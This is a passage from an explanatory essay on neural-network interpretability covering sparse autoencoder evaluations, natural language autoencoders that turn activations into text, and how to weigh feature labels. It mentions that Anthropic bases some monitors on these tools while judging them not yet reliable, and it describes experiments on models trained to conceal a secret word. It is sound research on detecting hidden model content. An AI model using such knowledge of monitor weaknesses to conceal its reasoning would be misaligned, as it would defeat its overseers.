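Testing a feature on images of an empty snowfield and a wolf on grass would quickly and largely settle whether it responds to wolves or to snow. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran such tests on a large scale, using pairs of artificial images that differ in exactly one attribute. They matched SAE features to human-annotated concepts and checked whether each feature changed when its concept did. Dictionaries of moderate size did best, and larger ones could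 do worse. But the recovery theorem for sparse dictionaries favours larger ones, because they capture more of the less common features. A researcher who wants features that match human concepts may therefore choose a different dictionary from one who wants as many of the network's features as possible.

### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe an activation vector in ordinary sentences without using a dictionary. Anthropic has made them a larger part of its work. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to decompose networks completely and towards research that could help with safety now or within about 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. A complete account of a model's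 mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to base some of its monitors on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn to practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The main tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. After training, the autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's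 *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter introduction, explains that the test is indirect because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the text can't be checked directly.

As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, this reward doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. Readability comes from two other choices. Before the main training, both copies learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. During training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point, which discourages texts that were improbable at the start. In effect, this is a naturalness ordering. It ranks descriptions by something like their length in a code that gives shorter encodings to phrases the starting model would readily write.

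If the training text never mentions wolves, the reconstructor could learn to produce the same vector from "about a dog" and "about a dog or wolf". Both texts would then earn the same reward for reconstruction, and their total rewards would differ only because of the penalty. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

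Researchers can partly measure how often the descriptions are wrong by checking their claims about the text the model was reading. Many of these claims were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

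Claims about what the model is planning or believes are harder to check. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and a description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into vectors, and shifted the model's activations along the difference between them. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, though it doesn't show that the rest of the description was correct.

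A verbaliser may also simply guess the surrounding text and paraphrase it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalisers on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions, though a clever reader might have guessed it from the hints in some of these cases. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced this problem by describing the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's. They recovered the secret word for most of the models.

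### When a ranking is a testable prior

A ranking can be a reasonable starting guess, because a few observations can correct it even if it is badly wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks, from human similarity judgements, that "wolf" is nine times as likely as "snow" to be the right label for the unit. Suppose also that a wolf detector would mistakenly fire for an empty snowfield 5% of the time, and that a snow detector would fire for one 95% of the time. If the unit fires for a photograph of an empty snowfield, the odds change from 9 to 1 in favour of "wolf" to about 2 to 1 in favour of "snow". If it fires for a second, and the mistakes are independent, the odds in favour of "snow" rise to about 40 to 1.

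This works because the labels predict different things about a photograph that the researcher can obtain. If no such photograph is available, both labels give the same probability to every observation, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many examples the researcher adds. The choice of label then rests entirely on the ranking. A researcher who presents that label as a finding is treating the ranking as a guarantee, which none of the six rankings in the table supports. Even the two most closely tied to training, weight norm and prevalence, describe tendencies that the data, the architecture or earlier training can override.

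There could still be indirect evidence for trusting a ranking. A researcher could take several hundred features for which conflict items exist, use the ranking to choose a label for each one, and then run the tests. If 90% of the labels passed, the researcher could be fairly confident in the label the ranking chose for a similar feature in the same network that nobody can test. The difficulty is judging whether that feature is similar enough to the tested ones. For example, a truth probe might do well on a thousand questions that people can answer, but if the truth and expert opinion coincide on nearly all of them, the results are little evidence of which one the probe follows when they differ.
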